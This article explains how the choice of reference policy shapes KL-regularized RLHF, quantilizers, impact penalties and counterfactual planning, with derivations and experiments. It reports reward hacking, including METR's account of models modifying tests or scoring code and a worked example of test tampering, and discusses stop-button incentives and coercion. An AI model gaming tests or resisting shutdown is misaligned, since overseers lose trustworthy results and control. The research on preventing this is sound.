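# How the choice of reference policy shapes regularized and counterfactual objectives

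## What a reference policy is and which objectives use one

A reference policy, which some researchers call a "base policy", is a fixed pattern of behaviour with which designers compare an AI system's behaviour. It is used in methods that limit how hard a system pursues a numerical score. Such a score usually captures only part of what the designers want, so these methods also tie the system to something else, such as the way an earlier version of the model wrote or what would have happened had the system stayed idle. Some methods compare the system with a distribution over actions, a course of events or an altered model of the world, and the shorter word "reference" covers all of these.

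### Policies, proxies and reward hacking

A policy gives the probability of each available action in any situation. A language model is one such policy. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text given all the tokens before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text.

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm shifts the system's policy towards actions that earn more reward. The true reward is what the designers actually want to maximize, but they can seldom write it down. For a self-driving car, it would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort and traffic law, and some of these are hard to measure. So designers train on a proxy reward, a score that they can compute and that usually rises and falls with the true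 reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained policies in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with many human drivers. The true reward was the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. Among ordinary human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the policy that maximized average speed had the autonomous cars block the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps were stuck. That policy scored about −57,380 on the true reward, compared with about −2,280 for a policy modelled on human driving. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, describes comparable behaviour in language models, which tried to raise their scores on programming tasks by modifying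 the tests or the scoring code.

Average speed worked as a proxy in the situations the designers had examined. People choose a proxy with some range of behaviour in mind, and within that range it rises and falls with the true reward. Nobody has checked whether this holds outside that range. Training that maximizes the proxy moves the policy to wherever the proxy is highest, which may well be where it greatly overstates the true reward.

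Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A proxy counts as reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that were never plausible, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. The reference policy's true reward serves as the threshold because a designer whose trained system does worse could have used the reference policy instead.

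This correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be for state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the worst true reward compatible with a given correlation, and it can be arbitrarily bad on those pairs. Their guarantee of improvement over the reference therefore holds only for policies that stay inside the reference's support, the set of state-action pairs to which it gives nonzero probability.

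Whether a policy is close to the reference depends on what is being compared. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each state, or each pair of state and action, over time. Two policies can choose nearly the same actions in every state and still have very different occupancy measures, because small differences add up. Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the proxy reward gives weight to saving money on insulin. One policy gives only slightly less insulin than the reference, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. When they penalized differences in action choice, the best policy scored about −73,400 on the true reward, no better than the reference at −72,600. Penalizing differences in occupancy instead, with the same kind of divergence, raised the best score to −48,900.

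### Measuring the distance

The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

This is the average log ratio of the two probabilities over outcomes drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy takes action X with probability 0.9 and action Y with probability 0.1, and training has moved the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

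KL(trained ‖ reference) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

All of the positive part of the divergence comes from Y, which the trained policy takes five times as often as the reference. If the reference gave Y a probability of only 0.001, the divergence for the same even split would be 2.76 nats, although the change in Y's probability would not be much larger (0.499 against 0.4). If the reference gave Y zero probability, the divergence would be infinite. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) describe the closeness that KL regularization provides as "safety-conscious" because very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference stay very unlikely under a policy that stays close to it.

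The order of the two distributions matters. In the same example, KL(reference ‖ trained) is 0.368 nats. For a policy that drops Y altogether, KL(trained ‖ reference) is only 0.105 nats, while KL(reference ‖ trained) is infinite. Training penalties normally use KL(trained ‖ reference), so the penalty is small when the trained policy gives up something the reference does occasionally and large when it takes up something the reference almost never does.

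### Four places for a reference

KL-regularized training treats the reference as something to stay near. The trained policy maximizes

expected proxy reward − β · KL(trained policy ‖ reference policy),

where β, the penalty strength, is the price of each nat. Developers use this objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of people's preferences scores a language model's answers. According to Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, the KL penalty is the most popular way to restrain such training as of 2026, and the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model from the previous stage, sometimes an earlier checkpoint of the reinforcement learning itself. Models that training has pushed too far produce repeated text, switch languages, or write mathematics that is easy to follow and badly wrong. Estimating the penalty is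 simple. The training program samples an answer from the current model, computes the log probability of that answer under both models, and subtracts. A small β lets the reward dominate and a large one holds the policy at the reference, with a closed-form optimum for every value in between.

In the traffic simulator, a KL penalty towards the human-driving policy brought the true reward to about −1,330, better than both the reference policy and the unpenalized policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a real designer could not see.

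A quantilizer samples from its reference policy rather than being penalized for departing from it. *New paper* (2015), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes this proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent starts with a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected utility, and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth of the distribution, and with q = 1 it reproduces the distribution. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. MIRI's example of the danger is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. If human traders rarely take actions that crash a market, those actions have little probability in the base distribution, and Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times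 that of the base distribution.

With an impact measure, the comparison is between states of the world. The agent receives

task reward − λ · d(actual state, baseline state),

where the baseline state belongs to some default course of events, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and λ is a weight. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that has to get from one point to another as fast as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. Going round the vase costs a little time and breaking it costs more in penalty, so the agent goes round. An agent whose task is to make an omelette still breaks the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Designers often build the baseline from a no-op, an action that stands for doing nothing; Krakovna and colleagues give it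 the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Other baselines are possible, and each creates incentives of its own.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) does not use the penalty. It describes a counterfactual planner for hypothetical machines with at least human-level general ability. The agent learns a model of its surroundings but chooses its actions using a planning world, a version of that model that the designers have deliberately made inaccurate in some respect. It finds the action that maximizes expected reward in the planning world and performs the same action in the real one.

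In one of Holtman's designs, the planning world ends after N time steps, although the real agent runs indefinitely, so the agent never starts a project whose benefits come only after those N steps. Another design protects an emergency stop button. In the planning world, people may press the button, but pressing it doesn't affect what the agent can do afterwards. Because the agent plans there, it has no direct incentive to guard the button in the real world, where the button works. Indirect incentives can remain, for instance if blocking the button would help the agent coerce people into serving its goal.

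### What a reference describes

Designers who choose a reference are making a claim about what it represents. They may take it to describe what is safe, what is normal, or what would happen without the agent, and these easily run together. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, define the baseline of an impact measure as the result of a "default" or "safe" policy, and then show how far apart the two words can be. A cleaning robot that does nothing is usually harmless. A car on a highway whose driving system does nothing will probably crash. In both cases inaction may be a fair account of how things go without the system's control, and in only one of them is it safe. (Even "without the agent" has two readings, since a machine that sits idle in a room can affect what people do there, and a machine that nobody ever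 installed cannot.)

Normal behaviour can also be unsafe, as when human drivers crash. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that their reference policy cover the range of behaviour in which the proxy tracks the true reward. This is a weaker requirement than safety, and a mediocre policy can meet it. In a simulated pandemic, where the policy sets the level of lockdown, their reference scored −12.26 on the true reward, compared with −2.65 for a policy trained directly on that reward. Cohen and colleagues start from a trusted policy, such as the conduct of randomly sampled humans. Their requirement is stronger: the policy need not be admirable in every way, but it must avoid the particular bad outcomes that the designers fear.

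A planning world is deliberately false and fits none of these descriptions. Its designers claim only that an agent that plans well in it will act acceptably outside it.

A reference policy is misspecified when it differs from the one that its justification calls for. This can happen because the reference is inaccurate. A training program rarely has access to the trusted policy, so it uses a learned imitation. If the data do not rule out an action that the trusted people would never take, the imitation may give that action some probability. A reference can also be accurate but model the wrong people. A perfect model of average drivers is a good guide to whether average speed is a sensible proxy in ordinary traffic, but a poor one for a designer who wants a car that never speeds. More data can reduce the first problem but not the second.

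### A decision with three actions

A single decision with three possible actions is enough to compare how the objectives respond to a misspecified reference. In a programming task, action A might be a routine reply that leaves the bug unfixed, action B a proper fix, and action C a change to the tests that makes the buggy program pass. The proxy reward is the score the system receives, and the harm is damage that the designers care about but the proxy doesn't measure.

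| Action | Probability under the intended reference | Probability under the misspecified reference | Proxy reward | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.90 | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| B (good) | 0.099 | 0.099 | 1 | 0 |
| C (exploit) | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2 | 100 |

The misspecified reference could be an imitation policy trained on too few examples to rule out C. Its extra probability for C comes from A, and the probability of B is unchanged.

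## How the reference determines the result of KL-regularized training

For any reward, reference and penalty strength, a short formula gives the exact policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective. This policy is the target of training, though a real run may not reach it, and the reference is one of its two factors.

### Deriving the best policy

Fix a prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y) the reference's probability for it, and r(y) its proxy reward. The objective is

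J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

The derivation here follows Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. First rewrite the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β). Both sums now have the same form and merge into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the expression in square brackets summed to one over all answers. It usually doesn't, so call its sum Z and divide by it:

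π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, so training can only change the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π* is the only optimal policy, provided that β is above zero and the reward has an upper limit. If a model cannot represent π* exactly, maximizing J still means minimizing KL(π ‖ π*) over the policies it can represent.

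In the three-action example with β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for the ordinary reply A, 7.39 for the proper fix B and 54.6 for the exploit C. Multiplying by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives these policies:

| Action | Best policy, intended reference | Best policy, misspecified reference |
|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 53.4% | 41.1% |
| B (good) | 43.4% | 33.7% |
| C (exploit) | 3.2% | 25.2% |

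The two references differ by less than one percentage point in the probability they assign to C, but the trained policies differ by 22 points. With the misspecified reference, expected harm rises from 3.2 to 25.2. The trained probability of B falls, although both references assign B the same probability, because C's larger share leaves less for the other options. Expected proxy reward rises from 0.50 to 0.84, so a designer who looked only at the proxy would prefer the misspecified reference.

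### What carries over from the reference

Dividing π* for one answer by π* for another cancels Z:

ln( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

The log-odds between two answers at the optimum equal their log-odds under the reference plus a term proportional to the reward difference. The intended reference gives C odds of 1 to 99 against B, and the misspecified one gives 10 to 99. After training, the odds are 0.075 and 0.75, which still differ by a factor of ten. This factor is the same at any penalty strength β, because β affects only the reward term.

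By the same equation, if the reference makes one answer k times as likely as another, the rarer answer needs a reward β ln k higher to become equally likely under the best policy. For an answer a million times rarer and β = 0.5, that difference is 6.9. Whether 6.9 is large depends on the scale of the reward. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out, multiplying the reward and β by the same number does not change the best policy.

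An answer with zero probability in the reference still has zero probability after reweighting, because multiplying zero by a finite factor gives zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) makes this point about OAPL, a method that trains toward a reweighted copy of a frozen reference. This target can keep or reweight the kinds of behaviour already present in the reference, but it cannot add new ones.

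For language models this protection is mostly theoretical, since they normally give every possible text a nonzero probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum then gives every answer a nonzero probability too. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes answers with a probability of exactly zero from answers so improbable that sampling practically never produces them. Training can make the second kind common without changing the support. Whether a bad answer stays rare therefore depends on how small its probability is under the reference, relative to the exponential of its reward.

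### The reference as a second reward

Suppose a designer replaces the reference π_ref by another, π′_ref. Since ln(π/π′_ref) = ln(π/π_ref) − ln(π′_ref/π_ref), the new objective equals

expected value of [ r + β ln(π′_ref / π_ref) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This is the old objective with a different reward, so changing the reference has the same effect as adding β times the log ratio of the two references to the reward. In the example, the added term is 0.5 · ln 10 ≈ 1.15 for C, 0 for B, and −0.005 for A. Training with the misspecified reference and a reward of 2 for the exploit gives the same policy as training with the intended reference and a reward of 3.15 for the exploit. An imitation policy with too few examples can therefore have the same effect as raising the reward for tampering with tests by more than half, which no designer would knowingly do.

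A single reference also works as a reward. The KL penalty splits into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + Σ π(y) ln π_ref(y),

where the entropy, −Σ π(y) ln π(y), is larger the more evenly a policy spreads its choices. The objective thus pays r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) for each answer, plus a bonus for spreading out. Under the intended reference the totals are −0.05 for A, −0.16 for B and −1.45 for C, so the action with the highest proxy reward has the lowest total. Under the misspecified reference C's total is −0.30, close to the other two. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) already lists "shaping reward" among the ways to understand such a prior policy. For tasks with many steps, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) has the term β ln π_ref next to the ordinary reward at every step.

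Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, use the identity to choose a reference for an image generator. Such generators usually run with "guidance", which means they make one prediction with the text prompt and one without it, then extrapolate from the unprompted prediction past the prompted one. Recent training methods often omit guidance to save computation, which makes the reference the unguided model, whose pictures are worse. By the identity, using the guided model as the reference instead adds a reward for pictures that the guided model makes more likely than the unguided one does. Cao and colleagues argue that this is most useful when the task reward, such as a reward for legible text, doesn't measure how good the picture looks. Their training penalizes a squared difference between predictions rather than the KL divergence itself, so the identity motivates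 their choice but doesn't describe the training exactly.

Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) plus a constant for each prompt. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that divides a model's probabilities after reinforcement learning by its probabilities before, and uses the log of that ratio as a reward for training another model. Dividing by a different reference would yield a different reward from the same trained model, so a policy alone doesn't determine the reward for which it is optimal.

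### Strong and weak penalties

As β falls from very large values towards zero, the best policy moves from the reference to the answer with the highest reward, provided that the reference gives that answer any probability. In the three-action example the path looks like this:

| β | B, intended reference | C, intended reference | C, misspecified reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
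| 1 | 22.9% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 3.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.25 | 58.2% | 32.1% | 82.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

The gap between the two columns for C is widest in the middle of the table. At β = 0.1 the accuracy of the reference hardly matters, because the exploit dominates under either one. A strong penalty keeps the exploit rare under both references, but it also keeps the proper fix rare. If the reference gave C a probability of exactly zero, the policy would converge to B as β approached zero, but a reference probability of one in a thousand is enough to make it converge to C instead.

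### The reference as a prior

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence (the likelihood), then rescales the results to sum to one (the posterior). In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret KL-regularized training this way, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood and the best policy as the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) is that probability, and π* is the reference's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. For most rewards, exp(r/β) is not the probability of any observation, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls it a "pseudo-likelihood" and the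 step a generalized Bayes update.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy produces only the text with the highest reward, or the few texts that tie for it, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible text. Few people want a language model with so little variety. With the penalty, the task is to match a whole distribution, which has two parts, specifying the right posterior and approximating it with a training algorithm.

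On this reading, a misspecified reference is a bad prior. It makes the target distribution wrong, so a better training algorithm only gets closer to the wrong posterior. In ordinary statistics a bad prior matters less as observations accumulate, but here the evidence counts once, with a weight of 1/β. Sampling more answers during training improves the approximation to π* but doesn't change π*. A designer can give the evidence more weight by lowering β, which helps if the reward is right. In the three-action example the evidence is wrong too, because the proxy reward favours the exploit, and only the prior counteracted it.

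Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little help in setting β. It also doesn't explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the prior either, so using any particular model as the reference needs a separate justification.

### A biased reference with a correct reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, study how the reference can bias the result even when the reward is exactly right. They use the standard model of human comparisons, in which the share of people who prefer answer y₁ to y₂ is exp(r(y₁)) / [exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂))]. For questions of taste or opinion, they want a language model to give answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. With β = 1, standard training multiplies the share of people who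 prefer each answer by the reference's probability of giving it, then rescales the products to sum to 1. The result matches people's preferences only if the reference gives the answers equal probability.

Suppose 60% of people prefer that a chatbot suggest tea and 40% prefer coffee, but the reference suggests coffee 90% of the time. The best policy then suggests coffee with probability 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86%, even though the reward reflects the majority preference for tea. If the reference suggested coffee 99% of the time, the best policy would suggest it 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the reference is so lopsided that one side's preference almost disappears from the output. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias.

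They looked for lopsided references in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by drawing two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities under the reference. One response's share of the pair's total probability was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect this is due to response length, because each added token lowers a text's probability, so a long response and a short one can have very different probabilities. The measurement is therefore weaker evidence about a model's opinions than it may seem. A model can recommend coffee in many wordings, and how often it does so depends on their combined probability, not on the odds between two particular texts.

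Xiao and colleagues also show that only one regularization term, −ln π(y), reproduces people's preferences exactly, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Its expected value is the entropy of the policy, and using it is equivalent to using a KL penalty with β = 1 towards a reference that gives every possible text the same probability. With this term, OPT-1.3B produced unnatural text. Its perplexity, which is low for natural text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model was not trained to distinguish them from sensible text.

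Their remedy brings the reference back in a smaller role. Where the reference gives a response a probability above some threshold, only the entropy term applies, and below the threshold the ordinary KL term returns. The reference therefore helps determine what counts as language, but it doesn't affect the relative probabilities of responses above the threshold. The gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. However, the outputs as a whole were usually less varied than with standard training, and on OPT-1.3B they were more than twice as long.

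Whether the reference's influence is a bias depends on the reward. In the three-action example, the pure matching penalty gives the exploit a probability of 66.5%, because a matching policy follows the proxy even where the proxy is wrong. The standard penalty with the intended reference and the same β gives it 0.6%. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts without a single correct answer, and their argument assumes that the reward is worth matching.

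### When many policies earn full reward

The reference has the most influence when good policies all earn the same reward. This is common in training on mathematics and programming, where a checking program scores correct answers 1 and all others 0. A policy that always repeats one correct answer and a policy that varies among thousands of them both score 1, so a reward-only objective ranks them equally.

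Even a tiny KL penalty creates a preference among policies that are always correct. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) proves that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the reference with all incorrect answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. Of all the always-correct policies, this limit has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Dymetman, a co-author of the paper, gives an example in which the reference assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 to five possible answers. If only the first three are correct, the limit assigns them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

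Two equally correct answers therefore keep the probability ratio they had in the reference, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) also note in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. They tested this with 100 actions, where two separate groups of 25 earned equal reward. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, kept choosing actions from both groups at every penalty strength above zero. Another method, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given a correct answer, ended up choosing from only one group every time.

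The same property is a problem when the checker accepts something it shouldn't. Suppose a test suite passes both the proper fix B and the exploit C, giving each a reward of 1. As β approaches zero, C's share approaches 0.001 / 0.100, or 1%, under the intended reference and 0.010 / 0.109, or about 9%, under the misspecified one. Because B and C receive the same reward, their relative probabilities depend only on the reference.

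The effect of a given β also depends on the reference, so two experiments with the same β but different references are not training at the same strength in any useful sense. Dymetman calculates that making 90% of a model's answers correct takes a β of about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. If the reference is already right 90% of the time, no reward pressure is needed.

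GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with equal rewards and a weak penalty, the target distribution itself tends to be concentrated. This fits the formula, since the target fully preserves a reference's strong preference for one correct answer.

Training can also produce a policy narrower than its target. In Dymetman's smallest demonstration, the possible answers are the 27 strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a string is correct if its first and last symbols match. The trained model picks each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the reference with the wrong strings removed. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol, although the other six correct strings make up about 49% of the target. At β = 0.1 it put 97% on just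 one of those three. At the weakest penalties, the difference in probability between the trained policy and the target (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.67, although a model of the same kind could have come within 0.37.

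## Reasons for anchoring to the starting model and what each requires

In RLHF, the reference is usually the model that reinforcement learning starts from. Developers make this model by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained language model to reproduce example answers, often written by people. There are four common reasons for using this model as the reference, and each depends on a different assumption about it.

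### Fluency, reward accuracy, trust and stability

The simplest reason to anchor to the fine-tuned model is that it writes fluent text, so staying near it keeps out nonsense that the reward model may overrate. For this, the reference only has to distinguish language from noise, which many models can do.

Another reason for anchoring is that a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, so its scores are most reliable for answers like the ones they compared. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), the main purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF is to keep the policy where the reward model's errors are small. This requires the reference to produce answers like those the reward model learned from.

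Like Cohen and colleagues, designers may also value the fine-tuned model as an imitation of people they trust. The reference must then give harmful actions about as little probability as those people do, and a model can be fluent without doing so.

The last reason is stability. Reinforcement learning uses recent samples to estimate which actions did better than average, and these estimates are reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the samples. Many algorithms therefore limit how far each update can move the policy. For this purpose, the reference should be the policy that produced the latest samples, so it changes as training proceeds.

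One model can serve all four purposes at the start of training, but often no single model does. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to comparisons of answers from an older model, then uses that reward model to train a new model.

| Reason | What the reference should be | Choice in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A competent language model | Either model |
| Reward accuracy | The source of the compared answers | The older model |
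| Trust | A close imitation of trusted people | Whichever imitates them better, possibly neither |
| Stability | The source of the latest training samples | The new model before its latest update |

This situation is realistic. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume in their proofs that both answers in every comparison come from the reference policy. But in the RLHF experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the reward model was trained on AlpacaFarm, an existing public dataset of comparisons, and the reference was a separate model that other researchers had fine-tuned.

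### When a proxy is accurate under the reference

Laidlaw and colleagues make the reward-accuracy reason precise by requiring a positive correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward. They measure it over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. They standardize each reward by subtracting its average over these pairs and dividing by its standard deviation, and r is the average product of the two standardized rewards.

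A learned reward correlates strongly with the true reward if its prediction error is small. If its mean squared error under the reference is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance there, the correlation r is at least 1 − ε, so an error of a tenth of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. But the error has to be small on the reference's outputs. If the comparisons came from another model, an answer that the reference gives 50 times as often as that model counts 50 times as much toward the error under the reference as it did in the comparison data.

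Whether a proxy qualifies can depend on rare behaviour. In the three-action example, suppose the true reward is 0 for the ordinary reply A, 1 for the proper fix B and −100 for the exploit C. For a reference that chooses C once in 10,000 tasks and B as often as before, the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.22. It is −0.10 under the intended reference, which chooses C once in 1,000 tasks, and −0.51 under the misspecified one. The score is therefore a reasonable proxy for the first reference but not for the intended one, although the two differ in only about one task in a thousand.

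A designer who checked 300 samples from the intended reference would have a 74% chance of seeing no exploit. In that case the measured correlation between the proxy and the true reward would be 1, because the two are equal in every sample without an exploit.

### A lower bound on the true reward

Suppose the correlation r is positive. Write R for the true reward, R̃ for the proxy, and J(π, R) for the average reward that policy π earns, with later steps discounted. Let μ be a policy's occupancy measure and σ a reward's standard deviation under the reference. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues then states that, for any policy that stays within the reference's support,

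[J(π, R) − J(π_ref, R)] / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · { [J(π, R̃) − J(π_ref, R̃)] / σ_R̃ − √[(1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref)] }.

The left side is the improvement in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. The first term in the braces is the improvement in the proxy, which the designer can measure. The second is a deduction for moving away from the reference, based on the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of μ_π/μ_ref − 1 over the state-action pairs that the new policy visits. The deduction is zero if the policy has not moved from the reference or if the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward.

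The chi-squared divergence enters the theorem through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. When both rewards are standardized, the proxy minus r times the true reward has mean zero and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. A new policy visits state-action pairs in different proportions, which can shift this mean. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the shift is at most the standard deviation of the difference times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

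In the three-action example, consider the reference that chooses C once in 10,000 tasks. If training raises B from 9.9% to 49.99% without changing C, the proxy improves by 1.34 standard deviations and the deduction is 1.31. Dividing the difference by r gives a guaranteed improvement in the true reward of 0.14 standard deviations (the actual improvement is 0.38). If B instead rises only to 49% and C rises to 1%, the proxy improves slightly more, by 1.37, but the deduction grows to 1.60 because C is now 100 times as frequent as under the reference. The guarantee drops to −1.02, and the true reward falls by 0.57 standard deviations.

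Maximizing the right side amounts to training on the proxy with a penalty of λ√χ², where λ = σ_R̃ √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues show that for small r the guaranteed improvement is at most about r/2 times √χ², so the factor 1/r does not mean that a poor proxy guarantees larger gains. They also construct a task for every r between 0 and 1 in which a better policy exists but no policy has a guaranteed improvement above zero. The exact optimum of the penalized objective is still never worse than the reference.

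Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about chi-squared using the theory of learning from fixed datasets. They show that the chi-squared divergence, unlike the KL divergence, measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the reference's answers carries over to another policy. With their chi-squared method, the number of comparisons needed to perform nearly as well as a given policy depends on the ratio of that policy's probabilities to the reference's, averaged over the policy's own answers. This average equals the chi-squared divergence plus one. Methods without such a safeguard generally need data that cover every policy that training could produce.

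The theorem compares occupancy measures because small changes in action can lead to very different states, as in the insulin example. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action choices cannot provide the same guarantee. For any penalty that is an f-divergence, such as KL or chi-squared, or an increasing function of one, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference. The distinction between the two kinds of penalty matters for models that hold long conversations or use tools, but it disappears for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, since its answers don't affect which prompts it receives.

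### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators, in RLHF, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered to it. In RLHF, they used a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion in place of the true reward. An occupancy measure is hard to compute directly, so they trained a second network to distinguish the trained policy's behaviour from the reference's, and used its output to estimate the log ratio of the two occupancy measures. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

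They trained five random seeds for each setting. The table gives the median true reward at the best penalty strength for each method.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on state-action occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
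| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Every policy trained without a penalty did worse than its reference. In glucose monitoring, the chi-squared occupancy penalty closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward, which scored −43.4. For RLHF, the last column uses a penalty on answers, which is equivalent to the occupancy penalty in that setting.

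The medians for RLHF are close, but the KL penalty was less dependable. When another language model compared the trained models' answers with the reference's, models trained with the chi-squared penalty won 52% to 54% of the time across the five seeds. With KL, the range was 12% to 54% because the run with one seed led to reward hacking. Models trained with chi-squared also beat the reference at five of nine penalty strengths, spanning a factor of 100, while those trained with KL did so at only two.

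Even the chi-squared penalty needs some tuning. In glucose monitoring, the largest strength tested equaled the proxy's standard deviation, which is at least as strong as the theorem requires. An exact optimum at that strength would do at least as well as the reference, but the trained policies had a median of −113.3, far below the reference. Errors in estimating the occupancy ratios or incomplete training probably caused the shortfall.

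The source of each reference policy affects what the results can show. In traffic, the reference was a network trained to imitate a standard model of human driving. In glucose monitoring, it imitated a conventional insulin controller that the simulator's designers had tuned, and in the pandemic setting, it imitated a mix of real government strategies and hand-written ones. For RLHF, it was a language model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm demonstrations. The grid-world reference was trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added to leave room for improvement. A designer without access to the true reward could not build this reference.

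Each environment had only this one reference, even in the additional tests, which changed the order of the training steps and a limit on the estimated ratios. The experiments are therefore good evidence about which divergence to penalize when the reference is reasonable, but they do not show how much is lost with a worse one.

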